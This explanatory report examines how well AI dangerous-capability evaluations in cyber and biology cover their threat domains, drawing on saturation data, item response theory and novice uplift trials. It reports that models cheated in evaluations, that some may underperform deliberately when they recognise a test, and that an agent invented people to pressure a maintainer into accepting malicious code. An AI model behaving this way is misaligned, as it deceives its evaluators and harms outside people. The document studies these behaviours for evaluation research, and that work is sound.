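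| AI research | Engineering tasks with a measurable result | Choosing problems and knowing when to give up on an idea | How closely the tasks match research inside a company |
| Escaping human control | Evading monitors when told to | Evading monitors unprompted; self-replication | How a model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |

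## How does choosing tasks for an AI model differ from sampling a curriculum?

Evaluators could fill some of these gaps as school test developers do, for example by writing a blueprint with separate rows for chemical weapons. Other gaps would remain because AI models learn differently from pupils and attackers behave differently from examiners.

### Nobody sets the syllabus for an attack

When a state publishes content standards for fourth grade, it decides what a fourth-grade test should cover. If the state removes probability from the standards, a test without probability isn't missing anything. Nobody can decide what attackers will do in the same way, and experts disagree about what they might do, so an evaluation suite can cover everything in its threat model and still omit a dangerous capability.

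Evaluators also revise their own ideas about which tasks to use. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, moved from public hacking puzzles to *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. The puzzles lacked some of the realism and complexity of real attacks, and few included defenders watching for intruders.

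AISI has described the tasks in its charts as representative subsets of its full suite. But readers have no official standard for judging whether the suite itself represents cyberattack. The nearest thing is a catalogue like MITRE's.

Part of the domain is also secret. AISI points out that government evaluators can use national security information in their tests. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, reported that American agencies had until August 1, 2026 to set up a classified process for testing leading models. Three days after that deadline, Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported that the White House had finalized a voluntary framework. Secrecy lets evaluators test for methods that only intelligence agencies know about. But two governments could also be testing quite different domains under the name "cyber"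 without anyone outside noticing.

### Models learn without a timetable

A teacher who writes a test on quadratics knows how many lessons the class had on them and what it studied before that. Because courses teach linear equations first, a pupil who can solve quadratics can nearly always solve linear equations too. Regularities like this help a teacher infer from a few items how a pupil would do on many others.

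AI companies assemble training data for purposes such as making a model good at conversation or programming. Nobody decides how much virology the data should cover, and outsiders usually can't find out what it contains. A model's abilities can therefore be uneven in ways that would be very odd in a person. When SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model outscored every human expert who had taken the Virology Capabilities Test. Yet on practical tasks it sometimes made beginners' mistakes, such as indenting a Python script wrongly.

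This makes it risky to guess which part of a task will stop a model. AISI's Cooling Tower range simulates an attack on an industrial control system in seven steps. No model had solved it by May 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos had both got stuck on the ordinary computer network that came before the control system, so their failures were little evidence about whether they knew enough about industrial control. A newer version of Mythos then solved the whole range in 3 of 10 tries, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports.

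### The attacker picks the task

A school reports a pupil's average score to estimate how well the pupil would do on algebra in general. An attacker, however, can use an AI model only for the tasks it helps with, and the model's weakness at other tasks doesn't matter if the attacker has another way to do them.

Suppose an attack has two routes, each with two independent steps. The table shows how often an attacker using each of two models succeeds at each step.

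| Model | Route A, both steps | Route B, both steps | Average over the four steps | Success on the best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Y | 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% | 50% | 81% |

The two models have the same average, but an attacker who knows Y's strengths succeeds more than three times as often with Y. An upper bound on the average would not show this difference either. Choice helps the attacker only between alternative routes, since every step within a route still has to work.

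Attackers can also choose how to word a request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. It attributes much of the risk to the few queries most likely to get a harmful answer. If one wording in 1,000 works, an evaluator who tries 100 at random has about a 90% chance of finding none that work, while attackers who share what they learn need to find one only once.

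Reporting only a model's best result would be the opposite mistake. With enough tasks, a model will do well on one of them by luck, and many attackers won't know which route suits their model. An evaluator can avoid both problems by reporting results for each route and repeating the tasks where the model did best.

### New tools open new routes

A threat domain can change because somebody releases a piece of software. School curricula also change, but the state announces the changes, so test developers can prepare for them.

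In biology, specialized AI tools for work such as protein design are becoming more numerous and more capable, but using them well has required deep expertise. RAND, an American research organization, warns that AI agents able to operate these tools may lower the expertise needed. A threat model that leaves out novices because they couldn't use the tools would then be out of date, as would a suite built on it, even though each item would be as accurate as before. In October 2026, AISI published tests of whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tool prevents less misuse than its developers hoped.

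Evaluators may not know all the routes through a network they built. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended range that had no deliberately planted way in, using paths that AISI hadn't intended to leave open.

### How quickly the tasks wear out

A benchmark is *saturated* when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores can't be used to tell them apart. Many biology and cyber tests were nearly saturated in 2025 and 2026. The table includes results from *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* by Help Net Security and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability.

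| Reported | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | WMDP and LAB-Bench | Both largely saturated | Ho and Berg |
| April 2026 | Virology Capabilities Test | GPT-5.5 scored 52%, above every expert | SecureBio |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones, a weakly defended AISI range | Mythos became the first model to complete it | AISI |
| May 2026 | AISI's narrow cyber suite | Mythos and GPT-5.5 scored near 100% on the longest tasks | Help Net Security |
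| September 2026 | Irregular's 22 "Atomic" challenges | GPT-6 Astra solved 20 at least once | Irregular |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs | AISI |

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the first models to solve it did so the first time AISI tested them. The institute's chief executive had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

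Some tests are still hard enough to measure improvements in AI models. Irregular's FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws, and GPT-6 Astra solved only a minority of its medium and hard challenges and none of its "Elite" ones. In biology, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks were no longer informative, but that a set of difficult ones still separated the models. Recent gains were concentrated in those difficult tasks, which researchers think matter most for real risks.

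The virology result shows that a test can stop being useful for one purpose while remaining useful for another. GPT-5.5 missed nearly half the marks on the 322-question version, and o3 had scored 44% about a year earlier, so the test can still measure progress between models. But a company that sets its threshold at the level of human experts can no longer use the test to show that a leading model is below it. The comparison between models and experts is also a little uneven, because SecureBio often gives experts only some of the questions, while models answer the full set at least ten times.

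#### Why the replacements have to be harder

Items on school tests wear out mainly because people see them. Test developers keep live items secret, limit how many test-takers get each one, and retire those that have been in use too long. They often try out new items, unscored, alongside the scored ones so that replacements are ready. A replacement can be about as hard as the old item because next year's fourth graders will know roughly what this year's did.

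Next year's models will be better than this year's, so an evaluator needs harder items as well as unseen ones. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, express this in a simple model where an item's power to separate models is:

φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z, between 0 and 1, is how far the item has leaked or become predictable. The function φ is highest when difficulty equals ability. Keeping an item secret holds z near zero but does not affect c. Esposito and Zhang also argue that the cost of new items rises faster and faster, because fewer people can write them. They assume this in their model, and their supporting figures come from a company that supplies expert labor, but the five months of work on Zero Energy make it plausible.

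The best survey of saturation, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), covers general benchmarks. It rated 29 of the 60 it studied as highly saturated. Benchmarks with hidden test questions were no less saturated than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help.

They also found that larger tests stay useful for longer. This is partly because their index divides the gap between top models by an estimate of measurement error, which shrinks as tests grow. If the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%, the index, where 1 means fully saturated, is 0.93 for a test of 100 items and 0.47 for a test of 10,000. A longer test does separate close scores better, but it won't help once every model can do every item.

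### Training on the test

"Teaching to the test" can mean spending more time on the objectives that appear in the test, drilling pupils in its format, or handing out the questions. Extra lessons on quadratics teach pupils some algebra, even if they crowd out exponents, but handing out the questions raises the score and teaches almost nothing.

*Contamination*, the presence of test items in a model's training data, is most like giving students the questions before the test, except that it can happen by accident. Companies collect large amounts of training text from the web, where benchmarks are often published. Developers can also train a model on material that closely resembles a benchmark without copying it, which is more like drilling students on the test's format.

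Contamination usually makes scores too high. On an algebra test, this leads a school to believe pupils have an ability they lack. On a dangerous-capability suite, it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but is unlikely to make a dangerous model look safe. If a model has seen the answers and still fails the tasks, its failure is, if anything, stronger evidence that it lacks the capability.

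For these suites, training a model to do badly on the test is the more worrying practice. Ho and Berg note that WMDP's developers designed it partly to help researchers make models "unlearn" hazardous information. A company could train its model until it fails WMDP questions and then report the low score as evidence of safety. The model might have lost the knowledge, or only learned to avoid questions of that kind. To tell which, the company needs questions that it kept out of the training, like those Li and colleagues withheld, and preferably ones that other people wrote.

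Esposito and Zhang recommend a pool of secret items that its owners keep replacing, combined with published procedures and independent oversight. School and licensing tests already work roughly like this. Publishing the items spoils them, but outsiders can find faults in how people choose and check them if those procedures are public.

### Getting a model's best performance

School testers usually assume that pupils are trying their best, and they give everyone the same time and tools. A model's result depends much more on what the evaluator provides, so evaluators put a lot of work into elicitation.

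A time limit can change the result of an evaluation. GPT-6 Astra's median time to solve Zero Energy was 42.6 hours, Constantin reports, so an evaluator who stopped every run at 40 hours would have recorded at least six of the 11 successes as failures. Evaluators also limit how much text a model may process. AISI found that raising limits on computing changes a model's measured ability and even how fast AI seems to be improving. In its narrow cyber suite, AISI capped each task at 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Help Net Security reports that without the cap, the models would succeed too often for AISI to estimate how long a task they could handle.

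The number of attempts matters for the same reason. The first version of Mythos that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 tries. If its true success rate was 30%, an evaluator who ran the range once would have had a 70% chance of seeing the model fail, while one who ran it ten times would have had a 3% chance of seeing the model fail every time.

A school can choose a time limit for convenience, but evaluators should base theirs on the threat model. The median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, which almost any criminal could afford, so a short time limit would be hard to justify. Some thresholds already assume good tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra meets the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability because of what it can do "with the right tools and access".

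Refusals complicate the scoring too. GPT-5.5 partly or wholly refused 23% of SecureBio's attempts at the DNA-screening task, but typically still submitted a partly correct answer. Cheating can inflate a score, and AISI found it in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform.

### Tasks that are too dangerous to set

Evaluators want to give a model everything an attacker would have, to see what it can do at its best, but this can put other people at risk. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened in 122 runs of two cyber ranges with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, which was common practice.

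In 10 of the runs, agents took action against real people and organizations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who spotted the code and refused to approve it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. In some runs, AISI had worded the task wrongly, so the agents believed they could solve it only by going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs where the instructions were correct.

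AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. During the pause, on September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level. On October 1, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work.

A pause like this removes the tasks that most resemble a real attack, which are the ones an official would most want to see. Even after the pause ends, tasks run under the new controls may differ from a real attack in a way that algebra items don't differ from the algebra students are taught, because an attacker's agent will have unrestricted internet access.

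### Where the contrast is weaker than it looks

School algebra is an unusually simple case for comparison. Licensing boards also deal with changing domains, so they repeat their practice analyses, and they keep their live items secret. Curricula are also open to dispute, as the changes to NAEP's weights show. And pupils learn from parents, tutors and videos as well as from lessons, so teachers don't know exactly what material their pupils have seen.

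Averages can mislead about people too, so a driving examiner can fail a learner for one dangerous mistake, however well the rest of the test went. Evaluators can reverse this rule in a dangerous-capability suite and fail any model that reaches the threshold on one complete route, even if its average score is low.

Evaluators have some advantages over schools because a model can answer every item in a pool many times. They don't need to divide short questions among examinees, as NAEP does, and they can measure how consistently a model answers each one.

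Evaluators can also link an old test to a new one more directly. School testers usually include some old items in the new test, because last year's fourth graders have since learned more and their scores on it wouldn't show what they knew then. A model stays the same, so an evaluator can give last year's model this year's test. When AISI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, the model failed every time. Without that result, the newer models' perfect record could have been due to either greater ability or an easy range.

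GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs are good evidence that it can reliably break into this particular network, but repeating a task doesn't cover more of the domain. The runs still count as one item, which AISI needed five months to write.

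## Can results on tested tasks stand in for untested ones?

If one realistic task takes five months to write, no suite will cover every kind of cyberattack. A suite that leaves out much of the domain can still measure models' overall ability in it if models that are better at the tested tasks are usually better at the untested ones too. Similarly, an algebra teacher can drop the six items on exponents and the test will probably rank the class in nearly the same order, because pupils who are good at linear equations and quadratics are usually good at exponents.

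Suppose a suite tests half of a domain, and r is the correlation, across many models, between scores on the tested half and the scores those models would get on the other half. If scores vary equally on both halves, the tested half's correlation with the whole domain is:

√((1 + r)/2)

When r is 0.9, this is 0.97, so the suite ranks models almost as well as a test of all the tasks would. Even when r is 0.64, it is 0.91.

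But when r is 0, the formula still gives 0.71, because the tested half is part of the whole. A developer could therefore report a correlation of 0.71 with the whole domain while knowing nothing about the untested half. The defense depends on r, and nobody can calculate r without testing some models on both halves.

### Predicting the answer to an item

*Item response theory* turns this defense into a formula. Many large testing programs use the theory to build and score their tests, according to ETS (2020), an American testing organization. Testers place each test-taker's ability, θ, and each item's difficulty, b, on the same scale. (In Esposito and Zhang's formula, θ was the difficulty of an item.) In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is:

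P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The other parameter, a, is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. Take a virology question with b = 1 and a = 1.5, on a scale where the average model has an ability of 0. The average model has an 18% chance of answering correctly, a model with an ability of 1 has a 50% chance, and one with an ability of 2 has an 82% chance. If a were only 0.5, the three chances would be 38%, 50% and 62%, and the question would be much less useful for telling which model is better. A third parameter can allow for guessing. With five answer choices, it would raise the average model's chance on the original question from 18% to 35%.

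A tester who has estimated a model's ability from some items can use the formula to predict its answers to items it hasn't attempted. This works only if all the items depend on the same ability. The tester also needs a and b for each new item, and normally estimates them from other test-takers' answers to it. NAEP's statisticians can do this because every item in the pool has gone to some pupils. If no model has attempted a task, the tester has no answers from which to estimate a and b.

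The theory also shows why easy items stop being useful. On an item with b = −3 and a = 1.5, models with abilities of 1 and 2 would both answer correctly more than 99% of the time.

Ellison and colleagues at RAND used item response theory and a scheme for interpreting the tasks to study what dual-use biology benchmarks show about new AI abilities. They found that many tasks no longer distinguished between models and that recent gains were mostly on the difficult ones. A total score can hide such gains. Suppose all recent models solve the same 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. Of the other 20, the older of two models solves 4 and the newer solves 12. The total rises only from 84 to 92, although the newer model solves three times as many of the tasks that still separate models.

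Researchers think these hard tasks are relevant to real-world risks, but the statistics can't confirm that. An item gets a high difficulty estimate (b) when models fail it, whether because it requires a rare and dangerous skill or because it depends on an obscure paper.

### What a shared label is worth

A developer might argue that a new biology suite is sound because it ranks models in the same order as an established one. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) examined how strongly such agreement supports that conclusion. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, using at most 1,000 items from each, and labeled each benchmark with the concept its developers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks had one of four capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 one of seven safety labels, such as bias or refusal. They then dropped four benchmarks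 on which the models' scores were too close together and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings, leaving 48.

Psychologists expect two measures of the same thing to agree (*convergent validity*) and measures of different things to agree less (*discriminant validity*). The capability benchmarks had good convergent validity but poor discriminant validity. Benchmarks with the same label usually ranked the models similarly, but a reasoning benchmark often agreed with a knowledge benchmark just as well as with another reasoning benchmark. Summarization was the only capability that the benchmarks clearly distinguished from the others.

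Desai and colleagues found the same pattern in answers to individual items. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted a simpler, one-parameter item response model twice, once with a single ability for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They then scored how well each version predicted answers they had held back, on a scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect. Using separate abilities improved the score by an average of 0.011 when a reasoning benchmark was paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning benchmarks, so sharing the "reasoning" label made no useful difference.

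The method can detect large differences. Refusal benchmarks reward models for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks penalize them for declining harmless ones. For pairs with one benchmark of each kind, using separate abilities improved the score by 0.062.

Safety labels were even less reliable. Benchmarks labeled refusal, safety detection or bias often agreed only weakly with others that had the same label, and the correlation between two of them was frequently near zero or negative. Benchmarks can agree weakly without being bad, since "bias" may cover several unrelated tendencies. But some do seem to measure something other than what their label says. One question in BBQ, a bias benchmark, says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might say "John" because it is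 biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ accuracy's correlation with reasoning benchmarks was 0.15 higher than its correlation with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

Desai and colleagues found that a benchmark's answer format had about twice as much effect as its label on how closely it agreed with other benchmarks (0.275 against 0.138). Benchmarks graded by an AI judge also tended to group together, whatever their subject.

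Capability benchmarks with the same label don't seem to have much in common beyond general ability. Desai and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't separate general ability from other factors, so strictly they compared labels with other labels. But general ability is the obvious explanation for why results on knowledge and reasoning tests agree so closely.

This pattern helps the case for accepting incomplete coverage, because if nearly all scores rise together, scores on the untested parts of a domain may well rise too. It also means that agreement with an established biology benchmark is poor evidence that a new suite covers biology, since a good reasoning test might agree with that benchmark just as well, so experts still have to examine the items. None of the study's eleven labels was a weapons or hacking ability, and every task was a single exchange, so the study can't show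 whether those abilities or long agent tasks follow the same pattern.

### Children's height and vocabulary

Height is a good guide to vocabulary among children aged 5 to 15, because both increase with age, but it is almost useless among children in the same class. Correlations between benchmarks could similarly be due to model size, since larger models tend to be better at nearly everything.

The master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) compares the results of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of language and reasoning puzzles. The average correlation between two parts was 0.64. The correlation was 0.93 between two parts that both involve looking up the properties of objects in a list, but only 0.11 between one about sports and one about working out who is lying.

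After Kearns removed the effect of model size, the average fell to 0.48, and a few pairs were slightly negatively correlated. At a correlation of 0.64, models' ranks on one part account for about 41% of the variation in their ranks on another, compared with 23% at 0.48. The models in Kearns's sample ranged from under 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to over 140 billion, but a developer deciding whether to release a leading model will usually compare it with others closer in size. The lower correlation is probably the better guide for that decision.

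Kearns also proposed a statistical model in which size influences several underlying abilities, which in turn influence the scores. Standard factor analysis attributed 72% of the variation shared by the 19 parts to a single factor. In Kearns's model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general ability other researchers have found is mostly a proxy for size.

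That conclusion looks too strong. Kearns fitted another version that left size out but kept the S-shaped curves of item response theory. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The curves, rather than the information about size, seem to have split the single factor. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 doesn't depend on this argument.

The thesis also directly tests how well results on some kinds of task predict results on another. Kearns left out each of the 19 parts in turn, estimated the models' abilities from the other 18, and used those estimates to predict the highest fifth of scores on the part left out. The squared error was 93% smaller than when predicting from size alone for one of the two list puzzles, but only 21% smaller for the sports questions. On average, Kearns's method had a smaller error than the main rival method (1.16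 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Even here, the parts that Kearns left out had been tested. Kearns used the lowest four-fifths of the scores on each part, from about 3,500 models, to learn how that part related to the underlying abilities. An evaluator with no results for a kind of task couldn't do this.

### Novices at a computer

These studies all compare test scores with other test scores. Dangerous-capability suites are often meant to indicate what a person could do with a model's help, so trials with people are a better check.

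Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. In one condition, participants could use AI models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the other, they had only the internet. Ten participants with no scientific background answered written questions and switched between conditions from task to task. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did longer coding tasks and stayed in one randomly assigned condition.

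With the models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues call this "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself was about 3.4 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models scored 27.7%, novices without them scored 5.1%, and experts without AI help scored 22.2%.

In one of the eight benchmarks, a long virology design task, novices with models did no better than novices without them (53.4% against 58.2%). All participants had received the research paper the task was based on, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed most of the models' advantage. If so, a small change to a task can remove most of the measured uplift.

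On some benchmarks, the models scored much higher alone than novices did using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, models alone scored 49.2%, while novices using models scored 25.3%. The novices could have nearly doubled their score by copying the right model's answers. A model's score can therefore be a poor estimate of what a person will achieve with it, even on the same questions.

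### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomized laboratory trial that CSIS described, which the research group Active Site ran. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual misuse filters. Nobody taught the novices any techniques or told them which materials to use.

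The main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three, as did five of the 76 without.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| Outcome | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | Completing all three core laboratory tasks |
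| Internet only | About 5% | 6.6% |
| Internet and AI models | Over 17% | 5.2% |
| Effect | Odds ratio 4.16 | Risk ratio 0.79 |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The laboratory result is compatible with the models having more than doubled the completion rate or having cut it by three-quarters. Far fewer people finished than Hong and colleagues had expected, so the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

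The individual steps suggest that the models helped a little. About 69% of people with models succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and its odds ratio of about 1.8 was well below the 4.16 in the computer trial. Hong and colleagues also divided four tasks into 22 steps, and the completion rate was higher in the group with models for 21 of them. In an analysis they chose after seeing the results, they combined all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The results are probably best summarized as a modest benefit that the trial was too small to measure precisely.

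Before learning the results, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. The trial can't rule out the ratio of those predictions, 2.25, which is inside the interval. But their estimate for the group with models was clearly too high, because four successes among 77 people make a true rate above about 13% unlikely.

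An attack requires more than success in the laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated even a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

### Why the scores didn't carry over

METR (2026) points out that in early 2025, o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. o3 was one of the models available in the laboratory. Part of the gap between that score and the trial's result may be statistical, but records of what participants did suggest other reasons.

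Laboratory work involves skills that a written question can't test, such as keeping samples free of contamination and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because they could watch someone do the work.

Benchmark questions also come from experts, who know what to ask and which details to include. A novice may not notice what has gone wrong, and so never ask about it, or may not recognize a bad answer. About 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded a picture. But heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, so getting novices to ask more questions might not have been enough.

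When participants had to assemble DNA, the models frequently recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with access to models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right items. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts and concluded that novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier, because the models often gave incorrect advice.

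This is a serious problem for the defense. Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their scores on benchmarks that included questions about assembling DNA, yet the models often failed when participants needed help with a particular assembly. Good results on the tested tasks didn't guarantee good results on the untested ones, even though the tasks were closely related.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice on the task where the advice had failed in the trial, so a repeat of the trial might show more uplift. The 2025 result is therefore weak evidence about what a novice could do with today's models.

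Developers have also begun to write tests for some of the missing kinds of work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which a model interprets raw experimental data. OpenAI says it wrote them because older benchmarks use images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory results are often ambiguous.

*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026; not the older LAB-Bench) tested a different skill, choosing the next experiment. For each of 20 decisions from real laboratory records, the model sees what the scientists knew at the time and has to choose what to do next. GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 40.8% of the grading criteria. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge, so a test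 of knowledge alone would have missed the weakness. Scores were low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model solved too easily.

### Ranks and levels

A correlation measures whether models rank in the same order on two sets of tasks, regardless of how high they score. Suppose three models score 10%, 20% and 30% on the tested tasks and would score 60%, 70% and 80% on the untested ones. The correlation is 1. If the capability threshold is 50%, the suite would place all three models below it, even though they would exceed it on the untested tasks.

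Correlations are therefore most useful for choosing between models or deciding which one to examine first. Even then, the models' ranking can change with the kind of task. SecureBio tested a pre-release model that set new records on question-and-answer tests but did no better than existing leading models on the agent tasks in ABC-Bench.

Evaluators need some results on the missing kind of task to estimate a level. They could give a few such tasks to a range of older models, work out how the scores relate to those on the main suite, and use that to predict a new model's score. Kearns's list puzzles suggest that this can work well when the two kinds of task are alike. When they are as different as the sports questions were from the other puzzles, evaluators would do better to test the new model directly.

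The relationship can also break if a developer deliberately changes one ability, for instance by training a model to fail WMDP's questions.

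## Does passing a suite support a claim about the whole domain?

A developer can't test a model on every task in a domain, and scores on some tasks don't reliably predict scores on the others. But the developer may not need to test them all. If every way of causing a harm includes a step that attackers can't manage alone and the model can't help with, the model's ability at the other steps doesn't matter.

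### The argument in five premises

Developers who treat a pass as evidence about a whole domain usually leave most of this argument unstated. It needs five premises:

1. The threat model lists every route that matters.
2. The tasks in the suite match steps in those routes.
3. On each route, at least one of those steps is necessary, so an attacker who can't do it can't cause the harm that way.
4. The testers got the model's best performance, or at least the best that an attacker could get.
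5. The threshold is right, so a model that stays below it gives attackers no dangerous help with the step.

The conclusion is that the model gives no dangerous help anywhere in the domain. If a premise is false, the model may still be harmless, but passing the suite does not show that it is.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) discuss similar assumptions about threats, tasks and elicitation, and they think that developers can't currently justify many of them well. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI.

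A threat model can omit a route to harm because nobody thought of it, and the AI being tested might find that route. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, suggest that a language model also trained on genomic data might spot biological threats that people miss. The conclusion about the whole domain could then be wrong even if every test in the suite were accurate.

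Tasks can also resemble a step without measuring it. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it will retire SecureBio's test of evading DNA screening. The company worries that the automatic grading rejects some approaches that would work and accepts some designs that wouldn't produce a functioning virus. The wrong rejections are the bigger problem for a claim that a model lacks this ability, because they make a capable model look incapable.

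The premise that a step is necessary fails if attackers can get around it. For example, a suite might test whether a model can find new flaws in software. Even if the model finds none, an attacker who can buy a stolen password still has a way in.

Poor elicitation can hide much of a model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. With better supporting software from another project, Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them given several attempts. If the danger threshold had been 50%, the first team would have reported that the model passed by scoring below it.

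Finally, a threshold can be too high because the developer measured the wrong people. Suppose the threshold is meant to be the score of a typical cybersecurity apprentice working without AI, but the developer estimates it by testing apprentices from an elite course. These apprentices score 40%, while typical apprentices would score 25%. A model that raises beginners' scores to 30% passes, even though beginners using it score higher than a typical apprentice.

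### Closing one route and closing all of them

A developer can rule out a route by showing that one necessary step is out of reach. But an attacker needs only one route, so the developer has to rule out every route to rule out the whole domain.

Suppose the threat model lists ten routes, and the developer is 95% sure that each one is closed. If the ten judgments are independent, the chance that all ten routes are closed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. There is then about a 40% chance that at least one route is open, even though the developer has good evidence about each one.

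| Routes | Chance that all are closed, if each is 95% likely to be | How sure the developer must be of each, to be 95% sure of all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 60% | 99.5% |
| 20 | 36% | 99.7% |

The judgments probably wouldn't be fully independent. If the testers gave the model too little time on every task, they could be wrong about several routes for the same reason. The chance that all ten routes are closed is between 50% and 95%, however the judgments are related. It is higher when errors tend to occur together, but then a single mistake can make the testers wrong about many routes at once.

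A developer can be much more confident that every route is closed if all the routes share a step. For instance, ten ways of stealing data from a company might all require the attacker to move from one computer to another inside its network. If the developer is 95% sure that the model can't help with that step, it can be 95% sure that all ten routes are closed. If only eight routes share the step and the other two need separate judgments, each made with 95% confidence, the developer's confidence that all ten are closed falls to 0.95³, or about 86%.

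Testing is also more efficient when the routes share a step. If a model fails 60 independently sampled tasks for each of ten routes, 600 in all, the zero-successes bound puts its success rate on each route's tasks at no more than about 5%. If it instead fails 600 independently sampled tasks on the shared step, the upper bound on its success rate there is 0.5%.

These figures leave out unlisted routes. If an official thinks there is a 20% chance of an unlisted open route, the 95% falls to 76%. More tests of the shared step can't raise it above 80%, because that would require a better search for routes.

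### How much does a failure show?

The researchers who have written about this inference disagree mainly about how much a model's failure on a test reveals about its abilities.

#### Low scores on easy tests

Ho and Berg think that a model that does poorly on public biology benchmarks probably adds very little biological risk, but that a high score is highly ambiguous. Benchmarks almost always leave out real-world complications, so a model that answers the questions may still be unable to help someone in a laboratory. Adding those complications is unlikely to improve the performance of a model that can't answer the questions.

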